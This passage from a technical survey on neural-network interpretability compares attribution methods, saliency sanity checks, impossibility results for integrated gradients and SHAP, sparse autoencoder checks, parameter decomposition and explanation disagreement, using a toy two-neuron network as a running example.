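*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* uses the more usual meaning of faithfulness, that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. By that standard, an explanation can be unfaithful even when it is based on a correct number. For example, the gradient of the bias d is zero at (2, 1), but it would be misleading to use this as evidence that d has no influence there. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced APD with SPD partly because gradient attributions are often poor approximations of causal importance.

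LIME is a problem even under Søgaard's own definition. The linear model it fitted to the two-neuron network did not exactly match the network's output at (2, 1), so either LIME is global after all or some local methods can be unfaithful. The distinction between two sources of error, a poor fit and a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct measurement, is still useful.

Søgaard also claims that no method in one of the four classes can be equivalent to a method in another, because the classes use different operations. But different operations can produce the same numbers. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 and rerunning the two-neuron network forward raises the output from 9 to 9.06, a rate of 6, and the backward pass gives the same rate. For a linear model without a constant term, occlusion with a zero baseline always agrees with gradient times input, although one is forward and the other backward. The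 distinction between forward and backward therefore describes how a method computes an explanation but does not settle what the explanation means.

Søgaard's taxonomy also leaves out whether an explanation is given in terms of inputs or parameters. An input gradient and a raw filter score are both local and backward, although one scores pixels and the other scores weights. Søgaard left form out on purpose, and in his book he calls sorting methods by form the "method-form fallacy". A less drastic repair is to keep form as a separate dimension. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu et al., 2024) lists the unit of explanation separately from its form. In its table, a method can have concepts as its unit and importance scores as its form, so it doesn't have to be classified under only one of the two.

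### The same techniques on different targets

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a repair that does separate inputs from internal parts. Three research communities separately study attribution to input features, to training examples and to model components, which can be anything from a neuron to a subnetwork. Shichang Zhang, Tessa Han, Usha Bhalla and Himabindu Lakkaraju argue that all three use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation.

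Perturbation covers both the occlusion of input features and the ablation of components. The corresponding test for a training example is to leave it out, train the network again and compare the outputs. The next table gives one method for each combination in their more detailed grid:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct perturbation | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
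| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Other values from game theory | Myerson value | Data Banzhaf | (empty) |
| Learned masks | L2X | (empty) | Subnetwork pruning |
| First-order gradients | Gradient times input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Second-order gradients | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | (empty) |
| Gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
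| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Some of the methods in these rows are closely related. Like integrated gradients, TracIn sums along a path, but its path is the course of training, and at each step it multiplies the gradient for a training example by the gradient for the test example. Datamodels fits a linear model, as LIME does, but to the outputs of many networks, each trained on a different part of the data. COAR estimates how the output would change if sets of components were missing.

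Attribution patching uses gradients to score a network's components. A researcher runs the network on a normal input and a corrupted one, recording the activations each time. Each activation's score is the difference between its two values, multiplied by the gradient of the output measure on the corrupted run. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas causal tracing needs a new run for every component it restores.

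The grid doesn't include parameter-space saliency, but the method would fit under first-order gradients for components if a filter counts as a component. It would then share a row with the input gradient and differ only in its target. This scheme gives no reason to expect every local gradient method to explain a network by its input features.

The four researchers see the three empty cells as research ideas. They suggest trying second-order gradients on components, since such gradients already work for inputs and training data. A cell may also be empty for a practical reason. Someone can learn a mask over input features without changing the trained network, but a mask over training examples changes the network, so every new mask could require more training.

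The grid's categories also overlap. The researchers place LIME under linear approximation but acknowledge that it also perturbs the input. They also list methods that fit none of their techniques, such as nonlinear surrogates and explanations based on sparse autoencoders. A larger omission is descriptions of what a neuron responds to. Every method in the grid divides credit for a model's output, so such a description fits only if the neuron's activation counts as the output.

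Some researchers prefer to keep the three areas apart because each has its own aims and standards of comparison. The case for a shared scheme is strongest when one kind of score misses something that another reveals. For example, scores for input features might not show that a model relies on a sensitive feature, while scores for components reveal neurons that encode a biased pattern.

### Describing the steps

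Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, gives up on finding one place for each method. The General Framework for Generating Explanations, published in October 2026, divides a method into steps and assigns each step one of five roles:

| Role | What happens in the step |
|---|---|
| Data interpretation | Someone establishes what the features mean and which changes to them are possible |
| Model interpretation | Someone reads a parameter, rule or circuit that the model actually uses |
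| Output interpretation | Someone records the model's predictions or scores |
| Post hoc interpretation | Someone runs a further analysis, such as altering inputs, computing attributions or fitting a substitute |
| Aggregation | Someone selects the findings and presents them to a particular audience |

Steps can repeat and come in any order. Each finding includes a record of its source, assumptions and limitations, so a reader can trace a claim in the finished explanation back to the step that produced it.

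LIME needs readable features, predictions for altered copies of the input, a fitted linear model and a presentation of that model's coefficients, so it involves every role except model interpretation. Integrated gradients belongs mainly to post hoc interpretation, even though it computes gradients using the model's internals. Testing with concept activation vectors is also post hoc, and someone has to establish what the concept means.

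The roles are particularly good at resolving an old confusion about decision rules. A rule counts as model interpretation if the model itself uses it to make predictions, and as post hoc interpretation if it comes from a decision tree that imitates the model. The two rules may look identical. Zhang and colleagues would put them in the same category of explanation, though their distinction between active and passive methods might separate them.

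Zhong does not classify parameter-space saliency or VPD. Under the assignment rules, computing Levin and colleagues' filter scores and fitting VPD's subcomponents would both be post hoc interpretation. Reading a subcomponent afterwards would count as model interpretation only if the network actually uses that subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues' ablation tests are meant to establish whether it does, so a careful record would have to list that use as an assumption.

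The roles in Zhong's framework do not by themselves distinguish an explanation by pixels from one by weights. LIME and parameter-space saliency both rely mainly on recorded outputs and an additional analysis, and only the content of the records would show that LIME scores words and parameter-space saliency scores filters. The framework also does not cover whether an explanation is faithful or whether anyone understands it.

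Some cases have to remain unresolved, such as a written rationale that nobody can trace to evidence, or a conclusion that depends on an expert's unstated judgement. The evidence for the framework is thin so far. Zhong compared it with two other frameworks on three methods he chose himself, and he did all the coding, so nobody knows whether other people would assign the same roles. Zhong proposes that at least two coders test the rules on unfamiliar methods.

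### Sorting five methods on two axes

A simpler response to the mixing that Søgaard criticised is to record separately, for each method, which part of the network it explains and in which terms.

| Method | Part explained | Terms used |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | One output, compared with the output at a baseline | Input features |
| LIME | One output | Words or image patches |
| Concept activation vectors | The score for a class | Concepts, represented by directions in the activations |
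| Parameter-space saliency | One mistake | Filters, which are groups of parameters |
| VPD | The network's weight matrices | Parameter subcomponents |

Integrated gradients and LIME are now classified close together because both can show a user, in the same terms, which words counted towards a prediction. Surveys had separated them by how they compute the scores, labelling them gradient-based and perturbation-based, or attributions and surrogates.

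Concept activation vectors are also easier to place if we separate what is being explained from the terms used to explain it. Speith found them under "concept models" in one paper and "meta-explanation" in another, while Zhang and colleagues classed them as attribution. The vectors explain a class score in terms of activations. Feature visualisation of a hidden neuron does roughly the reverse, explaining the neuron in terms of pixels. The label "hidden semantics" therefore fits feature visualisation well but concept activation vectors badly.

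Integrated gradients and parameter-space saliency share a cell in Søgaard's scheme. Here they differ on the axis of terms, because integrated gradients explains a model's output by its input features and parameter-space saliency explains it by the model's parameters. Søgaard overlooked this difference in his observation about local backward methods.

The phrase "explaining by parameters" is also ambiguous, because parameters can be the terms of an explanation or the thing being explained. Filters play both roles in the work of Levin and colleagues, who first explain a mistake in terms of filters and then use a map of pixels to explain why those filters scored so highly.

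VPD needs more than one row for the same reason. The decomposition explains the weights by subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues then describe a subcomponent by the words on which it is active, which explains parameters by input features. They also draw graphs of the subcomponents behind a single prediction, which explain an output by parameters. Whether VPD is local or global, and whether it explains by weights or words, depends on which of these results is meant.

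The two axes leave out how many inputs an explanation covers, how it was computed and whether it is correct, so each of these needs its own entry. Some methods also use two kinds of terms at once. For example, ASPD, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses both pieces of a weight matrix and autoencoder features. A user of such an explanation has to trust both the way the method split the matrix and the autoencoder that supplied the features.

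## Whether an explanation depends on what the network computes

A heatmap can look right without having anything to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps from several attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. A viewer who expects a bird's outline to matter for the label "bird" could easily mistake such a picture for an explanation.

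### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested which methods depend on the network by destroying what it had learned and checking whether its heatmaps changed. In the weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input. They also randomised single layers and left the rest alone. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

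The weight test covered Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. The label test covered only the smaller networks. The researchers measured the similarity of two heatmaps in four ways:

- rank correlation, which is high if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance;
- rank correlation of the absolute scores, which ignores whether a pixel counted for or against the class;
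- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two pictures;
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of edges.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight test because their heatmaps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed, no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

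Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values going back through each ReLU. In the two-neuron network at (0, 4), the gradient arriving at h₂ is v, which is −1, so the method discards it and gives x₂ a score of zero. The score would also be zero if v were −100, even though the output would then be −100 instead of −1. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result of guided backpropagation by a Grad-CAM map.

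The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. The rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute scores stayed high, and the bird in the photograph remained visible. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. For example, if a linear model has weights 2 and −1, and an image has a bright pixel of value 10 and a dark pixel of value 1, gradient times input gives 20 and −1. With random weights of −0.5 and 1.5, it gives −5 and 1.5. Both signs flip, but the bright pixel still has the larger absolute score, so a picture of the absolute values looks much the same.

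The label test gave similar results. Plain gradients changed substantially, while integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign and still showed the digit. Guided backpropagation changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues also explained why the heatmap for an untrained network can show the edges in an image. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. In an even patch of the image, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so the edge shows up in the heatmap whatever the filter has learned.

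### Disputes over the weight test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. When the label depended on a cup of espresso, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network but also highlighted the other object in a random network, so guided backpropagation passed. The design is good because the edges and the evidence are often in the same place in a photograph of a single object. Guided backpropagation still failed on ImageNet, but the result shows that a method can fail on one task and pass on another.

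*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested explanation methods on images and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, were sensitive to the weights. Some of its other results depended on how the researchers drew the random weights.

Researchers also disagree about which similarity measure to use, and the choice can decide whether a method passes or fails. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a finding by Binder and colleagues, from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), that similarity can stay deceptively high when researchers randomise a network from the output downwards, because some of the input's structure and the scale of the activations survive. The paper therefore leaves out SSIM and reports rank correlation and HOG. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), however,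 only SSIM registered a change after researchers randomised the last three fully connected layers of the classifier VGG16. The maps from a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals and a HOG correlation of about 0.99, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56.

The order of randomisation also affects the test result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a black-box method by shuffling the network's weights from the top down, from the bottom up, and one layer at a time. Shuffling only the fourth layer left a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original heatmap. At the same layer, the correlation was 0.02 in the top-down test and −0.18 in the bottom-up test.

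Passing the weight test is only weak evidence that a method's explanations are good. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and give each pixel a random score. Its heatmaps would change completely with the weights but explain nothing. The test is more useful for ruling out bad methods than for confirming good ones, and even a failure needs to be checked on more than one task and with more than one measure.

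### What integrated gradients and SHAP cannot guarantee

A heatmap that depends on the network may still not support the conclusions people draw from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a heatmap's scores can show how the output would respond if one feature changed a little. A loan applicant needs this information to decide what to change, and a hospital needs it to find out whether a classifier relies on a watermark in an X-ray.

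The theorem applies to methods that are both linear and complete. With a linear method, if the model's output is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. With a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem also needs two assumptions:

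- The feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and decides from the feature's score. Specificity is the probability of recognising a model where the output rises, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising one where it falls. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. According to the theorem, every rule for deciding from the score satisfies

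specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

A case with one feature shows why. Completeness then fixes the score, which has to be f(x) − f(x′). With an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, three small ReLU models compare as follows:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of raising x slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
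| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |
| 2 − x + 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | Output rises |

The models x and 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 1) have the same score, but near the input the first increases with x and the second decreases. The models x and 2 − x + 2·ReLU(x − 1) are identical for every input above 1, but the first scores 2 and the second 0. The score depends on the output at the baseline, which may be unrelated to the model's behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues use this in their general proof. For any local behaviour and any score, they construct a model that has both by adjusting it outside the local interval.

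A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, nor does a score of zero imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to show that certain eligibility criteria made no difference to patients' survival. The scores can still be correct as an account of the difference from the baseline, which is what integrated gradients measures, but they do not reliably predict how the output would change if a feature changed.

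### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst case, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies. One is a calculation for very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models.

The other reply is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset and explained their predictions on 20 test examples. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the resulting changes in output with the explanation scores. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method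 did well on images.

The image results are less damaging than they look. The researchers treated each pixel as a feature and tested a random sample of ten, but few people would expect an explanation to be reliable about a single pixel. The table results are harder to dismiss, since a column such as income is the kind of feature applicants ask about.

All of these methods recover the behaviour of a linear model. For small enough changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, the user can run the model on many altered inputs. With ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. The test would detect over 90% of sensitive models and produce no false positives.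 However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests scoring groups of features. Its own impossibility result shows that a single group of correlated features is enough to make individual scores fail, even for very simple functions. It also proves a positive result for group scores, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues leave the design of better attribution methods open.

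### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Sparse autoencoders explain activations, and researchers often judge them by how well a language model can describe their features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the weight test to these scores. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions:

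| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | Replaced all weights with random numbers that have the same mean and variance in each matrix |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, except for the matrices that turn tokens into activations and back |
| Initial | Used the model as it was before any training |
| Control | Kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time it occurred |

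A language model described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, based on examples of text. Using only each description, it then judged whether the tokens marked in other texts were ones that activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations were often similar too.

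A random network can score well because it still receives real text. Every occurrence of "it" enters the network as the same list of numbers, and fixed random weights turn those numbers into a recognisable pattern. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that pattern, and a language model can correctly describe it as "the word 'it'". The description is accurate, but it describes the text, not anything the network learned. The control breaks the link between word and pattern by giving the same word different numbers each time it appears.

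Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activate a feature. Features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract, while features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders have found what trained networks learn, not that autoencoders miss it.

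Other results also limit the finding. Heap and colleagues cite a study by Bricken and colleagues in which the same kind of score distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. One possible reason is that a word is already a meaningful unit of the input, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork is not.

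Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the directions of the features stayed at their random starting values. In another, the researchers fixed the patterns that activate the features, and in a third the directions could move only a limited distance. On activations from Gemma and Llama models, these versions came close to normal autoencoders:

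| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Calling the directions "random" overstates the contrast, because the version with limited movement could still partly learn them. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to change. Even so, if these measures depended heavily on finding the right directions, the gaps should have been larger.

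An experiment with artificial activations gives more direct evidence, because the researchers knew which features the activations contained. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. This failure is not inevitable, since the fourth type recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common.

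### Parameter components that cancel

Parameter decomposition seems better protected because its components add up to the network's own weights, although invented components can do this too, as in the lookup table of training examples. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also require mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the output stays correct when any combination of unneeded components is removed. In the two-neuron network, for example, a pair of components that cancel each other doesn't affect the sum, but removing only one of them can change the output.

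The earlier decomposition had two components, P₁ for the weights of h₁ and P₂ for those of h₂. Now add a component Q that contributes 5 to the weight u, and a component −Q that subtracts 5 from it. The four components still add up exactly to θ. At (2, 1), where h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, the output is 3u:

| Components removed | Value of u | Output at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 |
| Both Q and −Q | 3 | 9 |
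| Only −Q | 8 | 24 |
| Only Q | −2 | −6 |

Q and −Q are invented. Q could contain any numbers, including weights copied from another network, as long as −Q cancels them. Someone who removes everything except P₁ still gets the right output, so they may mistake Q and −Q for real mechanisms that are not used on this input. Removing only one of the two reveals the mistake.

Q and −Q must therefore count as used. This makes the explanation longer for no benefit, so a method that also favours few components should drop them.

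Random removal would quickly expose this pair, but it can miss many small components. Suppose 50 components each add 0.1 to u and another 50 each subtract 0.1. If each is multiplied by a separate random number between 0 and 1, the changes mostly cancel, and the output at (2, 1) typically moves by about 0.9. Removing all 50 negative components moves it by 15. VPD searches for such harmful combinations, though its decomposition of a language model broke down under the longer searches.

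A network can contain parts that really do cancel, such as two extra neurons that both compute ReLU(x₁), with weights of 5 and −5 to the output. Together they would never affect the output, but removing only one would change it, as with Q and −Q. The network does compute both values, so an account of its mechanisms should include them, though an account of its behaviour can leave them out. With Q and −Q, however, the network contains only the single weight u = 3, and nothing in it corresponds to adding 5 and subtracting it again.

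### What a fair test would need

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. An input attribution has no intermediate steps, so it cannot meet the second standard, which it was not designed to meet. For parameter components, the second standard is not strict enough, because the decomposition that includes Q and −Q reproduces every activation exactly when all four components are in place.

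A test that covers inputs, activations and parameters therefore has to use something that all three kinds of explanation can predict. One candidate is the output after a specified change to the input. Starting from (0, 4), where the output is −1, three explanations of the two-neuron network make these predictions:

| New input | Actual output | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients, read as a steady rate | P₂ alone |
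|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | −2 | −2 | −1.25 | −2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

P₂ does best because it keeps the ReLU, but all three fail at (3, 4), where h₁ becomes active. The ranking would depend on the choice of changes, as Han and colleagues found for input attributions, so the researchers would have to choose the changes in advance to suit a stated purpose. An explanation by activations, such as "h₂ is 1, and each unit of h₂ lowers the output by 1", can't be used to predict the output here until someone adds how h₂ depends on x₂.

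The test would also have to limit the size of the explanation. A complete copy of the network would predict every output without explaining anything, and P₂ already contains half of the network's parameters. Researchers would have to test the shortened version that people will read, because it may leave out important parts.

A comparison with a random network is useful for all three kinds of explanation, but its form must differ for each. Heatmaps should change when the weights do. Parameter components pass that test automatically, because components that add up to different weights must differ. It would be more informative to decompose a random network and check whether its components seem as meaningful to people, or to a language model, as those of a trained one. Heap and colleagues ran the equivalent check for autoencoders.

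The tests should also be equally severe. Bilodeau and colleagues judge attribution methods by the worst model in a large class, and Bushnaq and colleagues judge components by the worst combination of removals they can find. Interpretability scores for autoencoders, by contrast, are averages over features. A ranking of the three kinds of explanation based on these results would partly reflect differences in how severe the tests are.

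## Whether there is one correct explanation

Several explanations that contradict each other could all pass even a fair test. Anyone who talks about "the mechanisms" of a network or "the reasons" for a prediction assumes that there is one correct explanation. This assumption is questionable for parameters, input features and circuits.

### One function, many sets of weights

In the two-neuron network, multiply a and b, the weights into h₁, by 10, and divide u, the weight out of it, by 10. At (2, 1), h₁ rises from 3 to 30, and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase. The output is still 9 and the input gradient is still (6, −3). The same holds for every other input, but the gradients of the parameters change:

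| Parameter | Original value | Original gradient | Rescaled value | Rescaled gradient | Value times gradient, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 6 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| b | −1 | 3 | −10 | 0.3 | −3 |
| u | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 30 | 9 |

Ranking by gradient puts a first in the original network and u first in the rescaled one. Weight times gradient avoids this problem, because when rescaling multiplies a weight by some factor, it divides the gradient by the same factor. The standardised filter scores of Levin and colleagues also avoid it here. Rescaling divides the raw score of h₁ by 10 on every input, so it also divides the average and standard deviation by 10, and the standardised score stays the same.

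Parameter components do change direction. P₁, which holds the weights of h₁, goes from (2, −1, 0, 0, 3, 0) to (20, −10, 0, 0, 0.3, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.61. Someone comparing the two networks by their components might conclude that the networks use different mechanisms.

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 50 neurons has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders. The order doesn't matter for understanding a network, but it can differ between two networks, so comparing them weight by weight is pointless.

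According to a comment on the forum post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, mathematicians have shown that rescaling and swapping neurons are the only ways to change a ReLU network's parameters without changing the function it computes, except in networks that could compute the same function with fewer parameters. Weights picked at random would almost never produce such a network, but the commenter suspects that training pushes real networks close to one, citing how easily engineers can prune them. The theorems also don't cover networks that are only approximately equivalent.

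### Directions that change nothing

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call a network degenerate if many choices of parameters implement the same function. They think this degeneracy is a central obstacle to interpreting networks, and they describe three ways it can happen.

- **The activations in a layer depend on each other across the data.** Suppose x₁ and x₂ were equal in every example. The neuron h₁ would then need only a + b = 1, so weights of 5 and −4, or of 0.5 and 0.5, would do as well as 2 and −1. Whether x₂ inhibits h₁ would depend on which pair training happened to find. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours 0.5 and 0.5.
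- **The gradients passed back to a layer depend on each other.** While both neurons are on, raising h₁ by 1 and h₂ by 3 leaves y unchanged, so changes to the weights can cancel.
- **Two ReLU neurons are on for exactly the same examples.** If this were true of h₁ and h₂, we could replace h₁ with a neuron that computes their sum, ReLU(2x₁ − 3), and use y = 3h₁ − 4h₂. At (3, 4) the output is 3·3 − 4·1 = 5, as before.

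In the last case, the old neuron compared x₁ with x₂, but the new one ignores x₂. This also changes weight times gradient. For the weight from x₂ into the first neuron, it goes from −12 to 0 at (3, 4).

To measure how much freedom a network has, Bushnaq and colleagues compare its outputs with those of the same network under other parameters θ:

L(θ) = average over the data of ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ*)‖²

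Here θ* is the network's actual parameter vector. V(ε) is the volume of the region of parameter space where L is below a tolerance ε. The effective number of parameters is

N(ε) = 2ε × d log V(ε)/dε

If L grows with the square of k parameters and ignores the rest, V is proportional to ε to the power k/2, and N equals k. Free directions can't always be added together. If L = w₁²w₂², either parameter can vary freely while the other is zero, but they can't both vary at once, so the pair provides one degree of freedom instead of two. Choosing ε, which sets how much two functions can differ and still count as the same, is an open problem.

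The paper proposes describing a network in a form that stays the same under all these changes. It constructs such a form for dependent activations and synchronised neurons in fully connected ReLU networks. For each degree of freedom removed, at least one pair of variables in neighbouring layers stops interacting, which should make the network easier to read. A more practical version, the Interaction Basis, uses new axes for the activations in each layer and drops directions in which the activations don't vary or which don't affect the output.

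*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tested a version of this idea. The method worked on a modular addition network and a small image classifier. On two language models, including GPT-2 small, the interactions remained fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret, so removing some known kinds of freedom was not enough to produce readable units in those models.

### Data scientists with two heatmaps

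Rescaling weights or swapping neurons without changing the network's function can't affect an input attribution that depends only on that function. But different attribution methods can still disagree about the same function. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

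Nearly all of them thought the scores of different methods weren't directly comparable, so they didn't count unequal numbers as disagreement. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these answers into measures. For example, suppose two methods explain a loan decision with these top three features:

- income (+), debt (−), age (+);
- income (+), age (+), debt (−).

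Feature agreement is 1, because both lists contain the same three features. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only income has the same position in both. Sign agreement is 1.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. One comparison used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, rank correlations were negative on multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to rank low by the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

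On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of pixels, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Because the methods differed as well as the units, this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from using single pixels.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. This fits the finding of Han and colleagues that, on a linear model, the first pair gives the weights and the second gives the weights multiplied by the inputs. A feature with a large weight and a value near zero will rank high by the first pair and low by the second, and both rankings can be right.

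Practitioners had no settled way of choosing between conflicting explanations. In a separate study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent the paper was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because it favors plausible explanations, and an explanation that shows a model relying on something unexpected may be more useful.

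Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb for resolving them, five had no way to do so, and only two suggested measuring something like faithfulness. The sample is small, but the choice of explanation often seems to depend on who is choosing.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree, to a degree developers can set. This could spare users some confusion. But it changes the network and doesn't settle which explanation of the original network was right.

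### Compared with what?

A single method can also give several answers. With integrated gradients, the scores for (2, 1) depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 12 | −3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 18 | −6 | −3 |
| (0, 4) | −1 | 5.14 | 4.86 |

The scores in each row add up to 9 minus the output at the baseline. Across the rows, however, the score for x₁ can be positive or negative, and the score for x₂ can be positive, negative or zero. With (0, 4) as the baseline, x₂ falls from 4 to 1 on the way to the input, which switches h₂ off and helps to switch h₁ on. The score for x₂ is therefore positive, although a small increase in x₂ at (2, 1) would lower the output.

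*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reports that the choice of baseline can significantly change how image classifiers are interpreted. It treats each baseline as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. In a photograph, black might mean "no information", but it might also be the colour of the object.

Explanations that use different baselines do not contradict each other, because they answer different questions. A loan applicant's modest income may count in her favour compared with having no income, and against her compared with a typical successful applicant's income. The second comparison is the useful one if she wants to know why others got loans and she didn't. If a heatmap doesn't state its baseline, she can't tell which comparison it shows.

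### Tens of thousands of explanations for XOR

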